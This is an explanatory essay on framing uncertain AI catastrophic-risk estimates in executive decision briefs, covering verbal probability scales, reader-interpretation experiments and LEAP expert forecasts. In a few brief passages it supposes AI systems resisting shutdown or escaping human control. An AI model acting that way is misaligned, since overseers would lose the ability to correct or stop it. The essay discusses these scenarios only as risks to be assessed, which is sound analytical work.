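# Communicating AI Risk to Non-Technical Executives: How to Frame Uncertain Catastrophic-Risk Claims in a Decision Brief

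## What the executive has to decide, and why AI risk is hard to state

A decision brief is a one- or two-page document that sets out a choice, the evidence, the uncertainty, the options and a recommendation for someone with authority to act. Analysts write them about acquisitions, factory sites and lawsuits. AI is a difficult subject for a brief because well-informed people disagree about whether the worst outcomes are likely, when they might come and how bad they would be.

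In an ordinary case, a chief executive has ten minutes before the next meeting to approve or refuse a contract. The contract would let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in a company's software instead of only answering questions) order goods and pay suppliers without staff checking each payment. The executive has recently read one writer who thinks AI may kill everyone and another who thinks this is nonsense, but neither had this contract in mind. Whoever briefs the executive has to work out which parts of that disagreement are relevant to the decision.

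The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing booklet for policymakers, describes three views of AI. Some people think it is overrated and expect its present limits to last. A middle group sees a powerful but "normal" technology that firms and governments will absorb over decades. Others expect systems far more capable than humans and doubt that anyone could control them. Given the same facts about AI-assisted hacking, the first group sees an overblown threat, the second a manageable one, and the third grounds for drastic regulation. A ten-minute brief cannot settle who is right, but for the payments contract it mostly doesn't have to, because people in all three groups can agree that a program with access to the bank account might pay the wrong person.

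A decision brief differs from other writing about AI because someone has to sign at the end. A research summary follows the literature and may end by calling for further study. A reporter needs a recent event, and a campaigner has already decided what readers should do. The analyst writing a decision brief starts from the choice, leaves out true and interesting material that would not change it, and includes awkward material that might, such as the case against the analyst's own recommendation. By this standard, the Federation's booklet is a briefing only in a looser sense. It makes sensible recommendations, including early-warning indicators tied to decision points, but gives no probabilities or costs, so a chief executive could learn from it and still not know whether to sign.

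### The kinds of catastrophe, and what a company can do about each

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, though definitions differ. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines it in terms of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. The paper lists six such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical risk. For most companies, the claims worth sorting out are about misuse, loss of control and the failure of critical systems.

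Misuse means people do the harm and AI makes it easier. In Chin's breakdown of the biological case, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same knowledge serves medical research, so the hazard can exist for years without a release. In cyber attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists, AI tools cut the time, cost and expertise an attacker needs, from scouting a target to writing the code that breaks in.

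The booklet also splits risk into threat (who acts, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what follows when they do), which helps to show what a company can influence. A company's managers have almost no control over the threat. They have a good deal of control over their own vulnerability to hackers, through access rights and software updates, and some over the consequence, through backups. A haulage firm cannot stop anyone from making a pathogen for a biological attack, but it can prepare for a pandemic of any origin and support rules that make the weapon harder to build. A firm that sells synthetic DNA can also make an attack harder by screening its own orders.

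Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. What a company can do about it depends almost entirely on scale. If the company's own payment agent goes wrong, staff can cap the sums it handles, withdraw its permissions or switch it off, provided someone arranged for this beforehand. Those limits belong in the contract the executive is considering. If a developer's most capable system escaped control, the company could do nothing to stop it, and if the outcome were human extinction, there would be no aftermath to prepare for. The company can only help others prevent the event, through its choice of developers, the safety evidence it asks them for and what it tells legislators. An honest analyst will state in the brief that one customer has little influence.

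The gradual version of the risk is harder to classify. The Federation describes a possible decline in effective human control as AI moves deeper into decisions, particularly under time pressure. It says that having a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can exercise judgement. A contract that removes staff checks from payments contributes very slightly to that trend, and the executive does control the contract.

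Critical systems can fail without a malicious person or a hostile AI. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex, tightly coupled systems can combine into a disaster even when each component seems to work as intended. Chin's example is a highly optimised supply chain in which one minor disruption sets off a disproportionate collapse. A power grid operator can affect this kind of risk directly, while a company that buys the power can prepare for it, for instance by finding out whether it could run for a week without its automated systems.

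### The parts of a complete claim

Chin complains that people mostly describe the gravest AI risks vaguely and that few explain step by step how today's systems would lead to disaster. Chin's definition of risk, taken from existing standards, already includes sources, events, consequences and likelihood. Someone who has to act also needs a date, any conditions attached, and some idea of how good the evidence is. The right-hand column below shows how an analyst might add this information to the sentence "Experts warn that AI could soon cause a catastrophe." The details and figures in that column are invented.

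| Part of the claim | In the vague sentence | In a complete claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Missing | An AI-assisted cyber attack cuts off electricity |
| Date | "soon" | Before the end of 2030 |
| Condition | Missing | If anyone can download a model able to run such an attack unaided |
| Severity | "a catastrophe" | Ten million people without power for at least a week |
| Probability | "could" | 2% |
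| Strength of evidence | "experts warn" | Weak: trials on simulated networks, no past attack of this size |

"Could" can describe a chance of one in a million or nine in ten, which is why some organisations have adopted scales that give each probability word a fixed meaning. "Soon" may mean this budget year to a finance director and the next fifteen years to a researcher.

The condition is the part of the estimate that readers most easily forget. The 2% applies only if such a model becomes freely available. If the chance of that is one half, this route to a blackout adds 0.5 × 2%, or 1%, to the overall probability, and an executive who forgets the condition would think this part of the risk is twice as large as it is. An analyst would then add the chance of the same attack happening without the model.

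The word "catastrophic" can also cause a misunderstanding that is easy to miss. For *Managerial Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Riabacke (2006) interviewed twelve managers at two large Swedish forest companies for two to three hours each. Four of them stressed that they would avoid a risk if the consequences could be "catastrophic", by which they meant that the organisation could not cope if things went wrong. Chin uses the word to mean millions of deaths. An executive and an AI researcher can therefore agree that a risk is catastrophic while the executive is thinking of bankruptcy and the researcher of the deaths of a large part of the world's population.

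### Randomness, ignorance and confidence

A figure such as 2% can express two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness. A company that receives thousands of fraudulent invoices a year cannot tell which day the next will come, but its accountants know roughly how many to expect and what they will cost. Insurance and reserves will help the company more than studying each invoice more closely. The second is ignorance. Nobody yet knows whether some future AI system would resist a shutdown, but the answer is a fact about the system rather than a matter of chance, and better tests might reveal it.

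Decision theorists draw a related distinction between "risk", where the probabilities are known, and "uncertainty", where they are not. But four of Riabacke's managers regarded the two as almost the same thing. An analyst who writes "this is uncertainty, not risk" has probably told such a reader nothing. It is clearer to write "We cannot count past cases, because there are none."

Different kinds of ignorance also call for different remedies. *Coping with Uncertainty* analysed 102 people's reports of their own decisions and found that they distinguished between inadequate understanding, incomplete information and alternatives they could not tell apart. With the payments contract, staff may not understand how the agent chooses whom to pay, in which case they need an explanation. The vendor may not have handed over its failure rates, in which case somebody should ask for them. Or two contracts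 may look equally good, in which case more facts about AI in general will do little to help the executive choose.

Managers like to gather information. Riabacke asked twelve managers to rank six responses to a risky problem, with 1 as the favourite. "Collect more information" came top with an average of 1.68, while delay averaged 4.71. Gathering information is a good response to ignorance, as long as the information arrives in time. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask anyone proposing a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it before the chance to act has gone. The most convincing evidence about large-scale loss of control of AI might come only when it happens.

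Likelihood is an analyst's judgement of how probable an event is, and confidence is a judgement of how good the evidence for that estimate is. Either can change without the other. For example, if one vendor's payment agent makes 50 wrong payments in 1,000 trials and a rival's makes one in 20, both have a failure rate of 5%. If each agent then fails one more trial, the first rate rises only to 5.1% (51 in 1,001), while the second rises to 9.5% (2 in 21).

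If the executive had to sign today, could not withdraw later, and took both figures at face value, the two agents would carry the same expected loss. But further trials and a clause that lets the company withdraw are worth more with the agent that has had little testing.

"Low confidence" is easy to misread as "unlikely". An analyst who attaches low confidence to a 2% estimate means that the figure could be much too low or much too high, but a hurried executive may hear only that the event probably won't happen. Because evidence about AI catastrophe is thin, this misreading would tend to produce complacency. Readers can also make the reverse mistake of treating a speaker's certainty as good evidence, which can push them towards alarm or dismissal, depending on the speaker's view.

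### The reader across the table

The classic account of how executives take in such claims is March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987). They compared then-recent studies of managers with decision theory, in which a chooser weighs options by the average of their possible outcomes (the expected value) and how widely those outcomes spread (the variance). They concluded that managers do take risks, but decide differently from the way the theory describes. Managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability, and performance targets influence what they pay attention to. They also distinguish sharply between taking a risk and gambling.

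A 1% chance of losing $50 million and a 50% chance of losing $1 million have the same expected loss, $500,000, but many managers would call only the first a serious risk. Shapira's *Risk Taking* (1995), which draws on a survey of about 700 managers, found that they cared more about the size of a possible loss than about its odds, and that they built scenarios rather than making the probability estimates used in decision theory.

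A single summary number is therefore unlikely to help much. Only one of Riabacke's twelve managers said outright that he tried to calculate risk, and several admitted they sometimes set the figures aside on acquisitions and went with their gut. They may have been right to doubt the figures. Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) note in *What is risk to managers?* that scholars have no agreed definition of risk either, and that common measures such as variance fit poorly with how people perceive it.

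Extinction is the largest loss there is, so an executive who considers the size of a loss but not its probability may focus on AI extinction risk to the exclusion of everything else, or may dismiss the whole subject as absurd. The same reader may be unmoved when an estimate rises from 2% to 6%, even though the estimated risk has tripled. A short scenario with its probability attached seems likely to work better than either alone, though that is an inference from how managers reason about other things.

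The distinction between risk and gambling matters at least as much. Managers think nobody can change the odds in gambling, whereas skill or information can improve them in risk taking. Riabacke cites an earlier study in which 73% of managers thought risk was manageable, and all twelve of the Swedish managers agreed. If an analyst describes a catastrophe as a lottery in a distant laboratory, it falls on the gambling side, where an executive has nothing to contribute. The Swedish managers handled risk by buying insurance, running pilot studies, working through checklists and making suppliers carry part of the risk by contract. All of these methods could be used in the payments decision, but they would do little about a developer losing control of its most capable system, so the analyst should present the two problems separately.

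Executives may also respond differently to the same brief in a bad quarter. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum found in 1980 that managers whose firms were missing their target returns sought more risk, except where a loss could be ruinous. Several of Riabacke's managers said they would avoid all risk if the company's finances were poor.

March and Shapira's article is nearly forty years old, and Riabacke, who chose the twelve managers for variety rather than at random, warns against generalising from them. Executives also differ from one another. *Managerial risk interpretations* put an open question about risk to 61 managers in oil and gas, 66 in commercial banking and 28 in software, and found that their answers varied with the industry. *Promote or prevent?* (Miązek and Światowiec-Szczepańska, 2026) analysed the language of shareholder letters from 82 companies listed in Warsaw between 2011 and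 2020. Chief executives who wrote in terms of growth and achievement ran companies that took more strategic risk, while those who wrote in terms of duty and safety ran more cautious ones. Large annual bonuses were also associated with more risk-taking. These studies deal with ordinary business hazards such as new machines, acquisitions and volatile revenue, and none asked managers to weigh a disaster that might destroy their customers as well as their company.

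## The 1951 "serious possibility" estimate: choosing words and numbers

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow three years earlier. They reported that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, one of the report's most important readers, asked one of its writers what odds they had in mind.

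Sherman Kent, who told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken "serious possibility" to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

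The board had therefore misled its reader, but it had also misled itself. Kent found the second failure the more worrying, since this was the board's twenty-ninth estimate and nobody knew how many of the earlier agreements had been equally hollow. A vague phrase lets people who disagree sign the same sentence. If the report had said "our own estimates run from 20% to 80%", the chairman would have learned that the board had no common view, which is useful to know when planning for a war. (The invasion never came, but that doesn't show who was right. Even at 65%, there was a 35% chance of no attack.)

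Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made the same mistake when they reviewed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Among themselves, they put the chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

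Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. For everything else they drew up a chart of odds. They first assigned a number to each of eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support, so they started over, choosing the numbers first, and ended up with five levels.

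Many colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued that it gave language a bogus precision. They also argued, and Kent admitted, that plenty of readers are poets too and won't notice how carefully a writer has chosen between "probable" and "almost certain". Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

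### Four scales

Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, but official bodies later adopted such vocabularies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out seven probability bands in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", described in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has used the likelihood scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

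| Kent (1964) | US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK yardstick | IPCC likelihood scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
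| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

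An executive who reads papers from several of these bodies will see the same word used with different meanings. An American analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The British term "realistic possibility" is the kind of modified possibility that Kent wanted to abolish, and a reader who doesn't know the yardstick could easily take it to mean 10%.

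The three modern systems also rate confidence. British analysts rate theirs high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis and how quickly the situation is changing, and they explain in a sentence what makes the judgement uncertain. The IPCC has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree, and does not allow them to be treated as probabilities. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

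Analysts also confuse probability with confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define "confidence". The US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a chart of probability terms, but according to Friedman and colleagues its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or only that the evidence was weaker.

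### How readers take the words

Kent's poets predicted that readers would miss the intended meaning, and the experiments mostly support this prediction. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had meant by terms such as "very likely". One group saw only the sentences. Another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions with a click. A third saw the IPCC's official numerical range beside each term in the sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range there.

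The volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definition 53% of the time when the sentence had no numbers and 41% of the time when it did. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but the median reading was 33% without a number and 17% with one, so the typical reader's estimate was too high even when the sentence included the correct range. The wording of the test sentences may partly explain this, since one of them said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", a double negative that is hard to follow.

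The separate table of definitions helped little. When volunteers could consult it, only 13.5% of the ranges they gave were fully consistent with the definitions, compared with 6.1% when they could not. These figures exclude one term that the IPCC had not defined. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes that people often ignore glossaries in general. An analyst who puts definitions on the last page of a brief should assume that the executive will never look at them.

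A later study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, found the same result outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readers in every sample interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Numbers beside the words helped in every language. But they raised the share of readers who understood the terms as intended only from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's news summary, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

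The official definitions are partly at fault. Budescu argues that the IPCC's bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than what people ordinarily mean by those words. In Ho, Budescu and colleagues' *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), scales built from people's own use of the words were easier to understand than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence. In Budescu's summary of the climate data, about 40% of people's interpretations matched the new scale and 26% matched the IPCC's, so the new scale did better, but most interpretations still didn't match it.

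The choice of words can also affect whether readers think of reasons for an event or against it, even when the probability they infer is similar. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people, comparing "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability". In the first, 301 British residents took both to mean between 15% and 19% on average. They then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. After "it is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 91% chose a reason why there would be no flood, such as the distance from the river, compared with 43% after "there is a small probability".

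The choice of phrase also affected what people thought of the science. In the second experiment, with 481 people, 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility". In a later experiment with 802 people, a plain numerical range, 10–33%, worked much like "a small probability". Compared with "unlikely", both led readers to pay more attention to the chance that the event would happen and to assume that more scientists agreed. Neither made them more worried about climate change. This suggests that an analyst writing a neutral brief on AI can replace "unlikely" without alarming readers.

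Kent had noticed the problem sixty years earlier. In a footnote to the essay, he warned that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that a writer who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will sound far more dismissive than intended. AI catastrophe is an extreme case. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills millions of people. Kent's chart would label this "almost certainly not", and the three later scales would label it "very unlikely" or "highly unlikely". Each label is correct by its scale's definition, but any of them would encourage an executive to disregard the risk.

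Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that readers may also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how bad the outcome sounds. When the outcome is extinction, it is hard to guess what number a reader will attach to "remote".

### What the lowest band hides

Even a reader who has memorised ICD 203 will lose information at the bottom of the scale, because an American analyst would describe both a 1% and a 5% chance as "remote". For a hypothetical company that would lose $2 billion in a particular disaster and could remove the risk entirely for $40 million, the break-even probability is 40 million divided by 2 billion, or 2%. At 1%, the expected loss is $20 million and the company should not buy the protection. At 5%, the expected loss is $100 million and it should.

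The American scale has no term for probabilities below 1%, and the British scale has "remote chance", which extends down to zero. But governments plan for risks far smaller than 1%. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Britain's national security risk assessment generally includes an event if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. "Remote chance" therefore covers planning risks whose probabilities differ by a factor of 5,000. In the invented company, the expected loss at 1 in 100,000 is only $20,000.

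British planners deal with this by using numbers. For the public National Risk Register, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* has them state the percentage chance of a reasonable worst case before converting it to a score from 1 to 5. If an analyst copies only the score into a brief, readers will again have to guess the probability.

The words also don't specify a time period. A 1% chance each year is "remote" in ICD 203. Over ten years, if the risk stays the same and each year is independent, the chance becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, which is one band higher, "very unlikely". Two analysts who agree about an AI risk could therefore choose different words if one is thinking about next year's budget and the other about the next decade.

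Can anyone really tell 1% from 3%? Friedman and colleagues tested a version of this question on 888,328 forecasts about world politics, which 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. They scored the original percentages with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. Then they rounded each forecast to the middle of a verbal band and scored it again.

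| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven bands of ICD 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, like "we assess" or its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. For everyone else, rounding to the American scale loses almost no accuracy. The contrast between the first two rows is more relevant to catastrophe. With seven equal bands, the lowest runs from 0 to 14%, and rounding within it increased the superforecasters' error by 85.8% on average. Good forecasters evidently had some ability to tell a 2% chance from a 12% chance. The evidence for forecasters as a whole is mixed, since the median effect of rounding in that band was a slight improvement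 in accuracy.

These figures aren't evidence that anyone can judge a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI disaster by 2040. The forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average, and hardly any method could check a 1-in-1,000 forecast without thousands of similar cases. The Brier score is also poorly suited to very small risks. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, but the first forecast implies thirty times the expected loss of the second. The main reason to use numbers for very small risks is that a company may have to act differently at 3% than at 0.1%, whether or not anyone can prove which is right.

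### The charge of false precision

Many professionals would object that expressing a guess as a percentage doesn't make it more than a guess. The UK Government says it uses words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Official practice in Washington has gone back and forth. In January 1976, according to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main series of reports. By 2015, the agency was telling its analysts that it did not condone percentages.

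A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, who sat through debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely", thinks "likely" would have served the customer just as well. That will often be true. If a safeguard is worth buying at any probability above 0.1%, and nobody on the team puts the risk below 1%, further argument about the figure wastes everyone's time. If the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, though, the disagreement affects whether to buy the safeguard.

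Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the claim that numbers mislead decision makers. They ran survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. They reasoned that if numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who see percentages should be more willing to support a proposed action and less inclined to look for more information first. Instead, percentages made people more cautious about risky actions and more interested in further information.

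That is reassuring, but if executives react to numbers as the officials did, a percentage may give them another reason to wait. The Swedish managers in Riabacke's study already ranked "collect more information" first among their responses to risk. For some AI risks, the decisive information may come too late. The analyst can limit the delay by saying what new evidence could arrive before the deadline and what it would have to show to change the recommendation.

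The same experiments found that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, and the effect was greatest among those who were worst at the task. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The participants in all these experiments were officials, students or members of the public. Company executives can reasonably be expected to resemble the officials, who also make consequential decisions with little time, but the experiments don't test that.

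Analysts may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range. These figures described present facts and had fairly narrow ranges. An estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI that ranges from near zero to 20% might reduce trust more.

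The IPCC's guidance contains a stricter version of the objection. When evidence is limited and experts disagree, authors must report that without giving a likelihood, and they may not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". Under these rules, a paper on human extinction from AI would probably report only "limited evidence, low agreement", where Kent would have written "possible" with no modifier.

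This is defensible in a scientific review, but an executive still has to choose, and any choice implies something about the probability. Refusing to spend the $40 million in the earlier example makes financial sense only if the risk is below 2%. If the analyst gives no figure, the executive will supply one, perhaps from something they happened to read. Giving a wide range and explaining its weakness seems better, even if the top of the range is ten or a hundred times the bottom.

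Kent's office also learned how easily numbers get separated from their caveats. It once had to guess how a foreign power might divide a stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The staff feared that someone would detach the tables from the text, so they overprinted the tables in red with a warning not to use them without the text. Today, someone might copy a figure from a brief into a slide without its caveats. An analyst can't prevent this, but can put the date, the condition and the range close enough to the figure that leaving them out takes some effort.

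### Writing the figure down

The simplest remedy for vague words, and the one with the best evidence, is to print a number beside them. The experiments suggest putting the number in the sentence itself and, if the sentence needs a phrase, using "a small probability" rather than "unlikely". Readers also respond to how much an analyst claims to know. In Budescu, Broomell and Por's experiment, volunteers who saw narrower ranges narrowed their own.

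The cyber attack from the table in the first section might then read as follows, with an invented range:

> We estimate a 2% chance that, before the end of 2030, an AI-assisted cyber attack will leave ten million people without power for at least a week, if a model able to run such an attack unaided becomes freely available. Our range is 0.5% to 6%. Our confidence is low, because the evidence comes from simulated networks and no attack of this size has happened.

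In ICD 203's vocabulary, the first sentence would have read that there was "almost no chance" of the attack. Stating confidence in a separate sentence follows ODNI's rule, and giving the reason makes it harder to mistake "low confidence" for "low probability".

Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating both sides of a probability, because people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of survival. The analyst could add that there is a 98% chance of no such attack. For a risk this small, the addition may reassure executives more than it informs them, so it is worth including mainly when other wording in the brief is alarming.

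Writing "1 in 50" instead of 2% helps most with very small risks. Many people will find it easier to see the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 than between 0.1% and 0.001%. But the larger number now stands for the smaller risk, and a hurried reader can get this backwards. An analyst comparing several risks can avoid this by keeping the second number fixed, as in "20 in 1,000" and "2 in 1,000". None of the experiments described here tested this format on decision makers, and the next case shows that a change of format can greatly change people's own estimates of extinction risk, so it seems safest to give the percentage as well.

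Comparisons with familiar risks are harder to get right. A 2% chance lies between the chances of tossing five heads in a row (3.1%) and six (1.6%), which is accurate and easy to picture. But managers would see coin tossing as gambling, so the comparison could suggest that nothing can be done. A risk from the company's own records avoids this. For example, the executive already knows what the company spends on sprinklers, so an analyst might write that the chance is about the same as that of a serious fire at the main warehouse over the same period, if the insurer's figures support it.

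The insurer's estimate is based on thousands of recorded fires, but nobody has counted AI-assisted blackouts. Setting the two estimates side by side therefore makes the AI estimate seem more authoritative than it is. The analyst should say that the comparison concerns only the size of the probability, and that the fire figure rests on much better evidence.

The problem Kent discovered among his colleagues also has an easy remedy. The IPCC guidance suggests that members of a writing team each write down their own estimate before discussing it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. On the Board of National Estimates in 1951, this would have produced figures ranging from 20% to 80% before anyone had proposed the words "serious possibility".

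## The LEAP expert panel: reporting a probability of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks for numbers from the start, whereas Kent's board agreed on a phrase and learned about the numbers behind it afterwards. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, the institute asks several hundred people for probabilities and dates, collects their reasons, and publishes the median answers. An analyst who quotes LEAP can give a percentage, a deadline and a definition of the event, all of which the State Department's chairman lacked in 1951. These are still easy to misstate in a brief, and the institute itself misdescribed one of its results in its first report.

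According to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel began with 339 experts who answer monthly surveys. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments on world politics, and about 1,400 members of the public, weighted to resemble the US population.

The published figure is usually the median, with half the group's forecasts above it and half below, so it doesn't show how much the forecasts vary. In the early surveys, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of that variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

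*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Surveying the same people repeatedly lets the institute see whether the median moved because individuals changed their minds or because different people answered. It doesn't help if the panel was unrepresentative from the start, or if the wording biases answers in the same direction each time.

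The figures on catastrophe come from Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised that wave in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Wave 10 followed within a week, but the institute's report on it, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, deals with benefits, so an analyst writing in late 2026 would still use Wave 9.

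### Two events with similar names

The summary begins with a "major AI-driven harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks.

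The summary also covers a "global AI-related catastrophe", in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That is more than 800 million deaths in a population of about eight billion. The institute asked for this forecast under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. If progress is slow, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the overall figures, with no assumption about progress.

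| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In the same survey, the experts gave a 62% probability to a "major harm event" and 2% to a "catastrophe" by the same year. An executive who hears both figures without the definitions will reasonably conclude that somebody has made a mistake. An AI fault that brought down one full airliner would count as a major harm event, while a catastrophe would require at least 16 million times as many deaths.

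Comparisons between surveys are even more misleading, because surveys can define catastrophe differently. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on an MIT and University of Queensland survey of 272 experts. The article opened with a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. That looks nearly 70 times as high as LEAP's 0.3% by 2030. But the survey counted more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "intangible impacts" as catastrophic. A very expensive software failure that killed nobody could qualify but would fall far short of LEAP's threshold.

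### "Half by 2035"

The institute also asked when the 50-death event would happen, assuming it happens by 2050. On that assumption, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. The median expert gives a 62% chance that the event happens by 2050, so the overall chance by 2035 is about 0.62 × 0.5, or 31%. For superforecasters it is 0.70 × 0.5, or 35%. A hurried reader is likely to mistake the 50% for the overall chance.

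The next sentence of the summary gives a one-in-four chance of the event by 2031, without repeating the condition. The experts' estimate is therefore about 16% (0.62 × 0.25) if the condition still applies and 25% if it doesn't. The conditional reading seems more likely because the probability then climbs fairly steadily, from 16% by 2031 to 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050. On the other reading, it would, oddly, rise only six points between 2031 and 2035. The summary alone doesn't settle the matter, so an analyst who hasn't checked the question itself should leave out the 2031 figure.

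Even the 31% is approximate, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Imagine a panel of three:

| Invented forecaster | Event by 2050 | By 2035, if it happens | Event by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 62% | 20% | 12% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Median | 62% | 50% | 12% |

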